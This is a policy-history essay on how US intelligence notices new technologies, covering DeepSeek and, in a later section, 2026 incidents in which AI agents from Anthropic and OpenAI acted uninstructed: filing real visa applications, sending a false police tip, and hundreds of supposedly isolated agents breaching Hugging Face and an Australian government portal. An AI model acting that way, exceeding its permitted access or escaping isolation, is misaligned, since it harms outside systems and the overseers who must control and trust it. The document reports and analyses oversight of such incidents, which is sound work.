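In their annual threat assessment of January 2019, the agencies predicted that a "global race" to develop AI would speed the arrival of systems with national security uses, according to an extract in NDU Press' *2019 DNI Worldwide Threat Assessment* (2019). Congress had already created an advisory body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which delivered its final report in 2021. The report's chapter on the agencies, *AI and the Future of National Intelligence*, mostly recommends ways for them to use AI themselves. But the commissioners also wanted faster collection of scientific and technical intelligence, and analysts with more technical skill. They proposed an Emerging Technology Collection Executive to coordinate the work, and warned that none of their recommendations would succeed without substantial reform of security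 clearances.

In October 2021 the CIA's director, William Burns, created a China Mission Center and a Transnational and Technology Mission Center (CIA, 2021). According to CBS News' *CIA creates new mission centers focused on China and technology*, the technology centre was to follow foreign technological development, but it also had to cover economic security, climate change and global health. Burns also promised faster hiring and a fellowship that would bring outside experts to the agency for a year or two.

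The new centres are firmer evidence of effort than a line in a threat assessment, but the CIA did not publish staff numbers for either. Chinese AI could have belonged to both, which might have doubled the attention it got or left each centre expecting the other to do the work, as happened with India in 1974. In April 2021, VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reported Burns as saying that nearly a third of the CIA's workforce focused mainly on technology and cyber work. That figure probably includes many people who ran the agency's own systems and operations, and the number studying Chinese AI can't be worked out from it.

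The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private successor to the commission, tried to explain why coverage of foreign research was thin. Its *Intelligence in an Age of Data-Driven Competition*, written in about 2022, argued that the United States had led the world in technology since the Second World War and so had felt less need to know what rivals' scientists were doing. The agencies were also still moving people from counterterrorism to work on China, and security rules kept out many qualified candidates because they had lived in China.

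The same report described a decline in the agencies' open-source work. Intelligence experts had long estimated that more than 80% of the information the government needed was available publicly or commercially, but collection had weakened through several reorganisations, and analysts found the tools hard to use. Meanwhile, Chinese websites had begun to require users to give real names, local telephone numbers or official identification, so an agency that put off reading Chinese sources would find them harder to reach later. SCSP was campaigning for more spending on this work, but its explanation fits the allocation model well, because officials who expect their own country to stay ahead will give a low v to news of foreign progress.

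### What Biden ordered in October 2024

President Biden signed NSM-25, a directive on AI and national security, two months before the first of the DeepSeek releases. The directive, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), gave his national security staff and ODNI 90 days to review the president's list of intelligence priorities and the National Intelligence Priorities Framework. They were to recommend changes that would help agencies identify foreign intelligence threats to American AI companies and chip makers.

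This was mainly a task for counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping foreign spies. An agency could catch every Chinese agent at an American laboratory without learning how good China's own models were. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Biden presented American leadership in AI as a way to avoid strategic surprise. He acknowledged that competitors were working hard to catch up, but the public instructions on intelligence did not include an order to measure how close they had come. A secret annex on hostile uses of AI may have included one.

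The outcome of the review is also uncertain. MeriTalk's *White House Unveils AI Guidance for National Security, Bolstering AISI* reported that the memorandum made collection on rivals' operations against the American AI industry a top-tier priority, but the instruction was only to make recommendations. The 90 days ran out on 22 January 2025, two days after Donald Trump took office. Any resulting change to the rankings is secret.

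### The public signs of DeepSeek

DeepSeek, founded in Hangzhou in 2023, was owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer. It claimed that its January model, R1, beat OpenAI's o1 on several tests, and that it had developed its models for far less than the leading American laboratories spent. Within days its chatbot was the most downloaded app in more than 120 countries.

The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article from early 2025, lists clues that American analysts could have found. Chinese media had published admiring profiles of DeepSeek since 2023. They reported that it was pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at every kind of mental work, and that it was building a "massive" office of 1,950 square metres. These were weak clues, since many start-ups announce grand aims and an office of that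 size would hold only a few hundred people.

The article also suggests that analysts could have begun with local government policy. Hangzhou offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan a year (about $34 million) in vouchers for computing time, more than any other Chinese city. This would have pointed an analyst to Hangzhou, but not to any particular company there.

DeepSeek's own products were much stronger evidence. In May 2024 it released a model called V2 at prices so low that larger Chinese companies had to cut theirs, and in November it let the public try an early version of R1. It also published technical papers and its main models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable computers could run and test the models. SemiAnalysis, an American chip-industry research firm, wrote about DeepSeek several times before most politicians had heard of it.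 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recalled that some open sources had pointed out the company's importance months earlier.

A modest watch on models like these would have needed only one analyst. Spending two days testing the newest model from each of 50 Chinese developers would take 100 working days, or about five months, so the analyst could run the survey twice a year. A survey in late 2024 would have shown that DeepSeek was close to the best American companies, but not what its next model would do or how little the company would claim to have spent.

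### Whether American intelligence failed

Senior policymakers said they were surprised, and The Cipher Brief's article infers from this that the agencies had not gone beyond initial research. The inference is reasonable but far from conclusive, because an agency may have sent a warning that officials did not read or believe. Similarly, the public's shock at Sputnik was a poor guide to what the CIA had told Eisenhower.

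Pentagon employees reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as the autumn of 2024, which is some evidence that people in government knew of the company. But trying a chatbot is very different from assessing what it means for American policy, and nothing public shows that these employees told an intelligence analyst about it. Historians have the estimates and a post-mortem for India's 1974 nuclear test, but no comparable files are public for DeepSeek.

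The closest thing to an official admission came in July 2025, when Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agencies had historically not monitored technological and economic targets effectively enough (Washington Times, 2025). He was describing a general weakness, and as a recent appointee he had less reason than his predecessors to defend the old arrangements.

DeepSeek also surprised American AI companies, including OpenAI, whose model it claimed to have beaten. This partly excuses the agencies, because the companies had more expertise and a direct commercial interest in watching their rivals. However, the agencies' own rules limited what intelligence officers could learn from American companies. According to the Cipher Brief's article, agencies treated approaching an American company as a form of intelligence collection that needed careful scrutiny, so analysts faced a good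 deal of paperwork before they could ask an engineer's opinion of a Chinese model.

Anyone could test what DeepSeek's models were able to do, and testing cost little, so if no agency analyst was doing it, that was probably a mistake. It was much harder to check what the models had cost to develop, which depended on how many chips the company owned and how much it had spent on earlier experiments. An agent or an intercepted invoice might have helped, but before 2025 few officials would have thought a hedge fund's AI laboratory worth the risk to an agent. If the agencies had no secret source there, that is easier to defend than a failure to test the models.

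It is also unclear how much a warning would have helped. Officials might have reviewed the controls on selling advanced chips to China a few months sooner, or been readier to reassure investors. The releases injured no one and revealed no new weapon. The Cipher Brief article called for the agencies to cover foreign technologies even without a direct effect on military power. That much wider task would take analysts away from missiles and terrorism unless Congress paid for more analysts.

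### The response in 2025

Congress concentrated on protecting Americans from DeepSeek. In February 2025 two House members introduced a bill to keep its app off government devices, and in April the House committee on competition with China accused the company of sending users' data to China. Other bills that IAPS researchers discussed that summer would have required checks on the location of exported chips, or told the NSA to plan how to help AI companies resist foreign spies. None of these measures would have given the agencies more people to study Chinese laboratories.

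Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 addressed the gap. According to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, officials wrote it over 180 days under an executive order of 23 January, so the White House had commissioned it before most of the alarm over DeepSeek. One of its recommendations, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), was to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects", meaning those aimed at the most capable general-purpose systems. The work was to involve the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy, the National Security Council, the White House science office and the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

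This went further than Biden's instruction because it concerned the foreign projects themselves. But it was only a recommended action, with no deadline or budget. Many of the plan's other recommendations name a lead department, while this one names five participants and puts none in charge. The plan was still the president's AI strategy in January 2026, when the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) set out the questions for a hearing on it.

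CAISI produced some of the clearest public evidence of American monitoring. In September 2025 it published tests of several DeepSeek models and concluded that they lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. Such open testing could have begun a year earlier. IAPS researchers noted, however, that CAISI's survival had been in doubt until about six weeks before the Action Plan appeared, and that no law guaranteed its existence.

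The CIA's Ellis said that preparing for advanced AI meant taking "a very broad look" at different ways of achieving it. Such a broad look may matter more than watching DeepSeek's next model. According to The Washington Times, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had described Chinese work on connecting brains to computers and on putting AI into robots, including a pilot programme in Wuhan. Agencies that responded to DeepSeek by following only chatbots could make a mistake similar to that of Western experts in the 1980s, who looked for Iraqi centrifuges and missed the calutrons.

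In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that she would cut ODNI's staff by more than 40% and save over $700 million a year. ODNI does little collection itself, so the cuts did not necessarily reduce the number of people watching Chinese AI. But it maintains the priorities framework and is supposed to notice when every agency has left a subject to the others. It also housed an Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technology, which the Cipher Brief's writer had wanted to enlarge into a techno-economic intelligence centre. A month before the announcement, Jenny Marron of IAPS had warned that budget and staff cuts across the government would force agencies to make trade-offs in carrying out the Action Plan.

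### British and Chinese monitoring

British officials spoke about AI much as American ones did. In November 2021 Richard Moore, then head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, said that Britain's adversaries were investing heavily in AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology, and that China was his service's greatest priority. In January 2024 the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, judged that AI would almost certainly make cyberattacks more frequent and more damaging over the next two years. Its assessment did not cover the progress of particular Chinese companies.

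Britain's most visible investment was in testing. In 2023 the government founded the AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute. It examines leading models, most of them American, with help from the companies that make them. The institute gives British officials engineers who can judge a new model quickly, though it is not an intelligence agency. The public record does not show how many people at MI6 or GCHQ followed foreign AI.

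The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China has collected foreign research publications for the state since the 1950s. This open approach suits AI, because American researchers published many of the field's most important methods. Biden's memorandum also said that competitors had obtained American science through techniques including research partnerships, investment schemes, insiders and computer espionage. The Chinese agencies keep secret how they rank AI among their subjects. A government that believes it is behind has a stronger reason to study its rival than one that is confident of its lead, as SCSP's staff thought Washington was.

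### The threat assessment of March 2026

On 18 March 2026, Gabbard presented the agencies' new annual threat assessment to the Senate. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compared how it covered AI with how the two previous editions did. The table adds the 2019 edition.

| Edition | Main points about AI |
|---|---|
| 2019 | A global race, likely to produce capable systems for particular uses |
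| 2024 | AI is "moving into its industrial age" and could help rivals develop chemical weapons and new materials, or watch and coerce their citizens |
| 2025 | China has a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030, and Russia is using AI on the battlefield |
| 2026 | AI is a "defining technology for the 21st century" that militaries have already used in combat, and China is the most capable competitor |

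The 2026 edition of the annual threat assessment was the first with a section devoted to technological challenges, according to *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (Kozlowskyj, 2026). But the agencies were already concerned about AI before DeepSeek. *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report* (Taylor, 2024) described it as a major focus in March 2024. The 2024 hearing included several warnings about AI and election interference, but the 2026 assessment and hearing hardly mentioned the subject.

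It is much harder to tell whether money and staff followed. Kozlowskyj sees a conflict between the assessment and the administration's cuts to federal technology research, but research grants come from a different budget than intelligence. Another commentary, The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, questions whether Washington's posture matched the urgency of the assessment. Spending by subject is secret, so outsiders can judge only the visible changes, which were mixed. The CIA's leaders promised more attention and CAISI published its tests, but ODNI lost a large part of its staff. DeepSeek prompted no publicly visible surge in spending like the one after Sputnik.

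Trump's next directive suggests that the work was unfinished. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates to 5 June, rescinded and replaced Biden's memorandum. Trump ordered the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collection and analysis on foreign AI, from chips and data centres to finished applications and government policies. This turned the Action Plan's recommendation into an order with one official responsible. However, the order has no deadline, while many of the memorandum's other tasks are due within 90 or 120 days, and all the tasks depend on Congress providing the money. Trump also told agencies to use special hiring and pay rules to recruit AI experts, and to begin setting up a reserve of specialists from outside government,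 which suggests that they had too few of their own.

Both the order and the assessment treated AI mainly as a foreign threat. Gabbard (2026) told senators that people must remain in control of machines that might act "autonomously" against American interests, and she didn't limit this warning to Chinese machines, but her agencies' main task was to watch other countries. In July 2025, Oscar Delaney, another IAPS researcher, had noted that the Action Plan asked for little openness from American developers, although the models they were testing internally were ahead of any foreign rival's.

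## The AI incidents of 2026 and the government response

American intelligence agencies' threat assessment of March 2026 treated AI mainly as a tool of foreign governments. But the incidents that alarmed Washington later that year involved AI agents from American companies. These agents are programs that carry out tasks such as browsing websites or writing software with little human supervision. Some got into outside computer systems or sent false information to public authorities without being told to. The government's main review is not due until February 2027, so this case is unfinished.

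### Who noticed, and when

Anthropic, an American frontier AI developer, asked a model it was testing to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic also disclosed that in July a model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

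OpenAI's incidents were more serious. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. OpenAI's agents had also entered an Australian government data portal linked to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

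| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | When the authorities learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | Anthropic, which reported it | By early October |
| Australian portal (OpenAI) | June | OpenAI, in August | 10 September |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | July | Anthropic, in late September | Early October |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July | From that disclosure, at the latest |

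Only Hugging Face seems to have noticed an intrusion before the developer did. It soon got an explanation, because OpenAI, by its own account, discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. In the other three cases, the company whose model had caused the problem told the authorities.

The public also heard about the incidents out of order. *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, dates the start of OpenAI's incidents to the Hugging Face breach in July, but OpenAI's agents had entered the Australian portal in June. A government that relied on news reports would have thought the problem began a month later than it did.

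Even if the Australian intrusion happened on the last day of June, 72 days passed before the government heard of it. OpenAI reported the intrusion between 10 and 40 days after discovering it. Some of that delay may have been necessary, since a company has to work out what its agents did before it can give a useful account. The Philadelphia police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the false tip.

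Delays like these leave officials with out-of-date information. Suppose one such incident happens every 30 days and the government learns of each one 80 days later. At any given time, officials will be unaware of 80/30, or between two and three, incidents on average. The true number would be higher, because this leaves out incidents that developers never notice.

### Why the agencies could not simply look

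The best evidence of what an AI agent did is usually in the records of the company running it. If a Chinese company had built these agents, American intelligence officers could have tried to recruit one of its engineers or intercept its messages. They have much less freedom to do this to a company in California.

The National Security Act of 1947 denies the CIA police powers and internal security functions. Executive Order 12333, which has set the agencies' basic rules since 1981, counts a company incorporated in the United States as a "United States person" unless a foreign government directs and controls it. Agencies may collect public information about such a company and information it agrees to provide. But the CIA and the NSA may not collect foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about Americans' domestic activities. To intercept an American company's communications for intelligence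 purposes, the government generally needs an order from a special court under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. The government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and a model's misbehavior in a test does not make the company either of these.

Congress passed the 1978 act after investigators found that intelligence agencies had spied on Americans for political reasons, so there is a strong case for keeping these limits. The FBI may investigate suspected crimes at home, but it needs some reason to suspect one, and in most of these cases nobody outside the company knew what had happened. It is also unclear whom prosecutors would charge when an AI agent broke into a system without being told to.

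In the allocation model, the law keeps the effectiveness of secret collection on American developers close to zero, however high the stakes. An intelligence agency that assigned no collectors to OpenAI therefore did not repeat the CIA's mistake with Soviet uranium. Officials could still be at fault if they knew the agencies could not watch these companies and gave nobody else the job.

Australian agencies face different rules because OpenAI is a foreign company to them. But Australia is a close ally of the United States and shares intelligence with it, so it would have been reluctant to spy on an American laboratory. In practice, Australia depended on OpenAI to report the intrusion.

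### What testing bodies could see

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, now do much of the checking of American models. Their engineers can get better evidence of a model's abilities than most spies could. They work with the developers' consent, so they don't run into the legal limits on secret collection, but a company can decide what to show them and when.

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to develop a voluntary framework for this kind of access. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that a developer could let officials examine its most capable models for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner received them. The order does not let agencies use the framework to require licences or advance approval for new models.

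A government test shortly before release can show that a model is good at hacking or tends to ignore instructions. Such a test would have come too late for the visa applications and the Hugging Face breach, which happened while the companies were running their own tests. To learn of those incidents in time, a testing body would have needed people or monitoring tools inside the companies during development, or prompt reports from the companies.

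American officials have since focused more on this earlier stage. On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, joined the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in publishing voluntary practices that cover incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. According to Hoefer, the three agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

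This definition separates a model that crosses a boundary by itself from one that a hostile user has tricked into doing so. Nobody had hacked the model that made the visa applications, and they seem to fit the definition. The agencies also want to hear about near-misses, events that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident. They ask companies to keep records that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

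Reports of near-misses could be especially useful because near-misses should be more common than incidents that reach an outside system. Similar reports from several companies might reveal a pattern that none of them could see alone. Stoll asked for something like this in 1988, when each victim of a computer intrusion knew only about its own losses. But the 2026 guidance is voluntary, and the government cannot easily tell whether a company that reports nothing had no incidents or did not report them.

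### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump hosted technology executives at the White House, where Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

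Prokerala's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026) reported that, according to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, companies would review their own risks, outside auditors would check them, and boards of directors would independently review the auditors' reports. This could help directors restrain their executives, but it would inform the government of an incident only if a company also passed on the auditors' findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

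On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, who had been Director of National Intelligence since August. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. According to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026), Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would also take part. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

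Clayton is a lawyer with no background in the technology industry. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that he led his law firm's cybersecurity practice and later chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) mentions that the AI industry could set up its own body to write safety and security standards. Clayton's experience may matter if he allows this, since American stockbrokers already have such a body, which the commission supervises.

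Putting the Director of National Intelligence in charge gives the head of the intelligence community a formal role in deciding how American companies should report incidents, but it does not give the agencies any new power to collect information on those companies. The task force's charter, as summarised in Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, includes a review of how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents. Clayton's panel is also to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities, which seems to rule out waiting for Congress.

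The visa applications gave the task force its first case. Its leaders said developers must disclose incidents immediately and warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". At their first formal meeting, on 15 October, they adopted the charter and began the 120-day period, which ends on 12 February 2027. They put Michael in charge of designing a reporting system and asked the president's science advisers for a study of AI risks, including "model control and accountability". Stan (2026) notes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that, by the White House's account, they discussed no new laws or rules.

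### What had changed by December

In early December most of the response was still plans and promises, but some of the promises now had deadlines. Officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported what they agreed. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that stop models entering systems "in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Outsiders will find it much harder to check how much access an auditor gets than whether a company has named one.

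The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November, under two officials who report to the attorney general. The task force is meant to protect American AI from foreign states, international criminal groups and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Such threats are real, but they did not cause the 2026 incidents, in which no one had told the agents to do what they did.

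There is less public evidence of new money or staff. On 12 November senators responsible for spending bills proposed extra funding and protection for staff at CISA. This was still a proposal, and CISA mostly helps defend networks rather than finding out what AI developers' models are doing. Trump's June memorandum had already ordered the intelligence agencies to prioritize foreign AI. Any later order about collection could be secret, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence about what the agencies are doing abroad. At home, legal limits make a large secret effort less likely.

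On 25 June, before the Hugging Face breach, a House member introduced a bill that would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). The incidents added pressure, but Congress did not quickly pass a law. In mid-September Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal urged congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Two days later Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026) counted eleven AI bills that had passed through committee, none of which had reached the House floor.

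The elections of 3 November gave the Democrats majorities in both houses from January. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. That figure probably overstates concern about runaway agents, because the question also covered data centres, which many people oppose for their use of power and water. In its survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects bills on the safety of frontier models but thinks divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

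Two of the pending bills would give the government more information about AI. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to their most powerful models before release, along with information about training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to review each model and could take another 30. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand the reporting of safety incidents, but its Republican co-author had not yet agreed to her changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

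House members of both parties also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. When an AI system malfunctions, caucus members plan to find out why through their contacts in companies, the government and the intelligence agencies. The caucus might get answers to Congress faster than a formal inquiry, but it can learn only what someone has already noticed and is willing to share.

### The channel to China

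An AI agent that accidentally enters a foreign government's network can be mistaken for a spy. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that it had not ordered an attack if American AI agents reached sensitive Chinese systems. In 1998, American investigators took three weeks to learn that teenagers, not Iraq, had broken into military computers.

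At their summit in Washington in September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments had not publicly settled what counts as an incident or who would answer at each end. They might define "incident" differently, since the word could cover both a stolen model and an agent that has escaped its limits. A few days after the summit, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI.

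Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for better coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state outlet Global Times. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Both governments promised more cooperation, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

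A working channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would do little to speed up the discovery of incidents. An American official cannot warn Beijing about an intrusion that the developer has not yet noticed or reported. Likewise, the channel's value to Washington depends on whether Chinese companies tell their government about incidents and that government is willing to pass the news on.

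### The argument over a light touch

The administration argues that heavy regulation would slow American companies and help Chinese ones. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal in October. He said a country in the lead would be better able to deal with AI's dangers, including those from its adversaries. Trump has also argued that law enforcement can handle people who misuse the technology.

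Competition with China is a stronger argument against compulsory reviews than against compulsory reporting. Reviews of up to 60 days for each new model could put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals release models every few months. Reporting a past incident would cause little delay, unless officials used the report to stop the company's work. The law enforcement argument fits the 2026 incidents poorly, since nobody had misused the agents.

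The administration has sometimes taken a harder line with AI developers. In June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The government could evidently act against a developer, but it had more trouble learning what was happening inside one.

Critics say that voluntary measures leave too much to the companies. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reporting and government authority to halt the use of catastrophically risky models. Mint's opinion article *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind* described Washington as having been "concerningly disengaged" from overseeing the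 industry until very recently.

Some of the critics' remedies would not have helped in 2026. Gottheimer's reviews would take place before release, so they would have missed incidents during earlier tests. Anthropic's own draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Based on what is publicly known, the visa forms and the police tip fell far below that threshold. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

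Mandatory reporting would address the delays more directly, but as Hoefer points out, a candid report may reveal what engineers knew and which safeguards failed, and a prosecutor or someone suing the company could use it as evidence. A company that expects this has a reason to investigate slowly and write vaguely. GovAI, a research organisation, recommends finding ways to encourage early and candid reports. Protection from some legal consequences might do that, but it could also shield a careless company, and people harmed by its agents would have good reason to object.

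## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In most of the seven cases, someone had warned about the subject before the incident that made it prominent. The table compares what followed. The entries for how long it took to start new intelligence collection are the least certain, because governments announce new offices far more readily than new collection.

| Case | Earlier warning | Priority before the incident | Incident | Time until new collection | What grew | Did it last? |
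|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Soviet atomic bomb | Calcium shipments, 1946–47 | High for the threat, low for the detection budget | Test of August 1949 | Days for extra flights, years for a full network | Air sampling, seismic and acoustic stations | Yes |
| Sputnik | CIA estimates and Soviet announcements | High for missiles, low for a satellite | Launch of October 1957 | 4 months to approve Corona, 34 to get its first pictures | Satellite photography and missile analysis | Yes |
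| India's nuclear tests | Secret reports and a Japanese diplomat's tip, 1971–72 | Low | Test of May 1974 | Little change after 29 months | Mainly estimates | Partly, but India surprised the agencies again in 1998 |
| Soviet biological weapons and Iraqi calutrons | Suspicion of a site in Sverdlovsk; Iraq's known nuclear ambitions | High for the countries, low for the techniques | Anthrax outbreak of 1979; Gulf War of 1991 | 6 months to a first CIA report on the outbreak; months in Iraq | Reports on one city; later, nuclear inspections | Nuclear inspections did, but biological weapons got no equivalent |
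| Computer intrusion | RAND's advice in 1967; Stoll's intruder, 1986–88 | Low, with no clear owner | Morris worm, 1988; Solar Sunrise, 1998; military breach, 2008 | Weeks in 1988, 10 months in 1998, about 2 years after 2008 | Response teams, then military commands | Yes, through several reorganisations |
| Chinese AI | DeepSeek's papers and models, 2024 | Rising on paper since 2019 | DeepSeek's releases, December 2024 and January 2025 | 8 months to published government tests; secret collection unknown | Open testing and orders to collect | Too early to judge |
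| AI incidents of 2026 | An intrusion in Australia in June, unnoticed until August | Largely outside the agencies' legal reach | Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | None known by December | Task forces and company pledges | Too early to judge |

### Noticing, ranking and paying

A government may neglect a technology by failing to notice it, by giving it low priority, or by giving it high priority without providing people and money.

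Few of these cases are complete failures to notice. Western agencies missed the Soviet Biopreparat network, but they already suspected the military site in Sverdlovsk. They also missed Iraq's use of calutrons, but they knew that Iraq wanted a bomb. The AI incidents of 2026 come closer to a complete failure, since officials learned of most of them only when a company reported them.

India's 1974 nuclear test is the clearest case of officials noticing a development without making it a high priority. In 1972 the State Department recorded that India could easily test a device and that collecting intelligence on the subject had a modest priority. The officials Clifford Stoll called about an intruder in his computer system also saw a problem, but told him it was somebody else's responsibility. President Eisenhower believed the forecasts of a Soviet satellite but didn't much mind who launched first.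 DeepSeek may belong with these cases, but outsiders can't tell without the agencies' files.

The Soviet bomb and Soviet missiles were both high intelligence priorities, but the programmes to monitor them were underfunded. In 1947 the Air Force received an order to detect Soviet nuclear tests but no money to do it. Ten years later its reconnaissance satellite programme had so little money that work nearly stopped. An earlier predicted date for the Soviet bomb might have brought the test-detection programme more money. Eisenhower's advisers had already told him how little the country knew about Soviet missiles, so the satellite programme did not need a better forecast.

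Terrorism before September 2001 is the best-documented case of a high-priority subject that lacked resources. *Counterterrorism Resources*, a chapter of the Joint Inquiry report that the Senate and House intelligence committees completed in December 2002, found that counterterrorism funding at least doubled at most agencies in the decade before the attacks, while funding for other subjects fell or stayed flat. The number of CIA staff working on al-Qaeda almost doubled after the group bombed two American embassies in Africa in August 1998, but it remained small. One CIA officer recalled being told, after her superiors refused an appeal for more resources, that people would "have to die for them to get resources". Louis Freeh, then director of the FBI, asked for 1,895 more agents, analysts, linguists and other staff over three budgets and got 76, or 4%.

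Officials disagreed about whether the agencies lacked money or refused to move it. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, said that he and the budget office had repeatedly asked the CIA to find less important programmes to cut, and that the CIA claimed it had none. Former budget officials said that they had generally approved requests tied specifically to terrorism, but that the agencies had mostly asked for general improvements. The agencies replied that policymakers kept demanding intelligence on everything else. In 2000 the NSA tried to shift money internally, but other agencies objected because they relied on its intercepts. The inquiry could not determine who had refused what, because the White House withheld the agencies' original budget requests.

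Earlier incidents also competed for the same staff. When al-Qaeda bombed the embassies, George Tenet was still working out how to move more people to weapons proliferation after the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests three months earlier. Early in 1999 he moved more than 800 analysts to support the NATO bombing of Yugoslavia. The allocation model predicts this competition, since a surge on one subject raises the threshold for assigning staff to all the others.

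Even officials with access to the files find it hard to separate ranking a subject as a priority from paying for work on it. Agencies budget for officers and satellites, and a CIA officer abroad might report on a country's politics, an arms shipment and a terrorist group. The Joint Inquiry concluded that the agencies could not quickly determine which missions their staff were carrying out. It counted 17 CIA analysts assigned to al-Qaeda in 1999, nine of them in the Counterterrorist Center. Zegart's figure for that centre in September 2001 was five. The difference may be a real decline or a different way of counting.

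### How an incident moves attention

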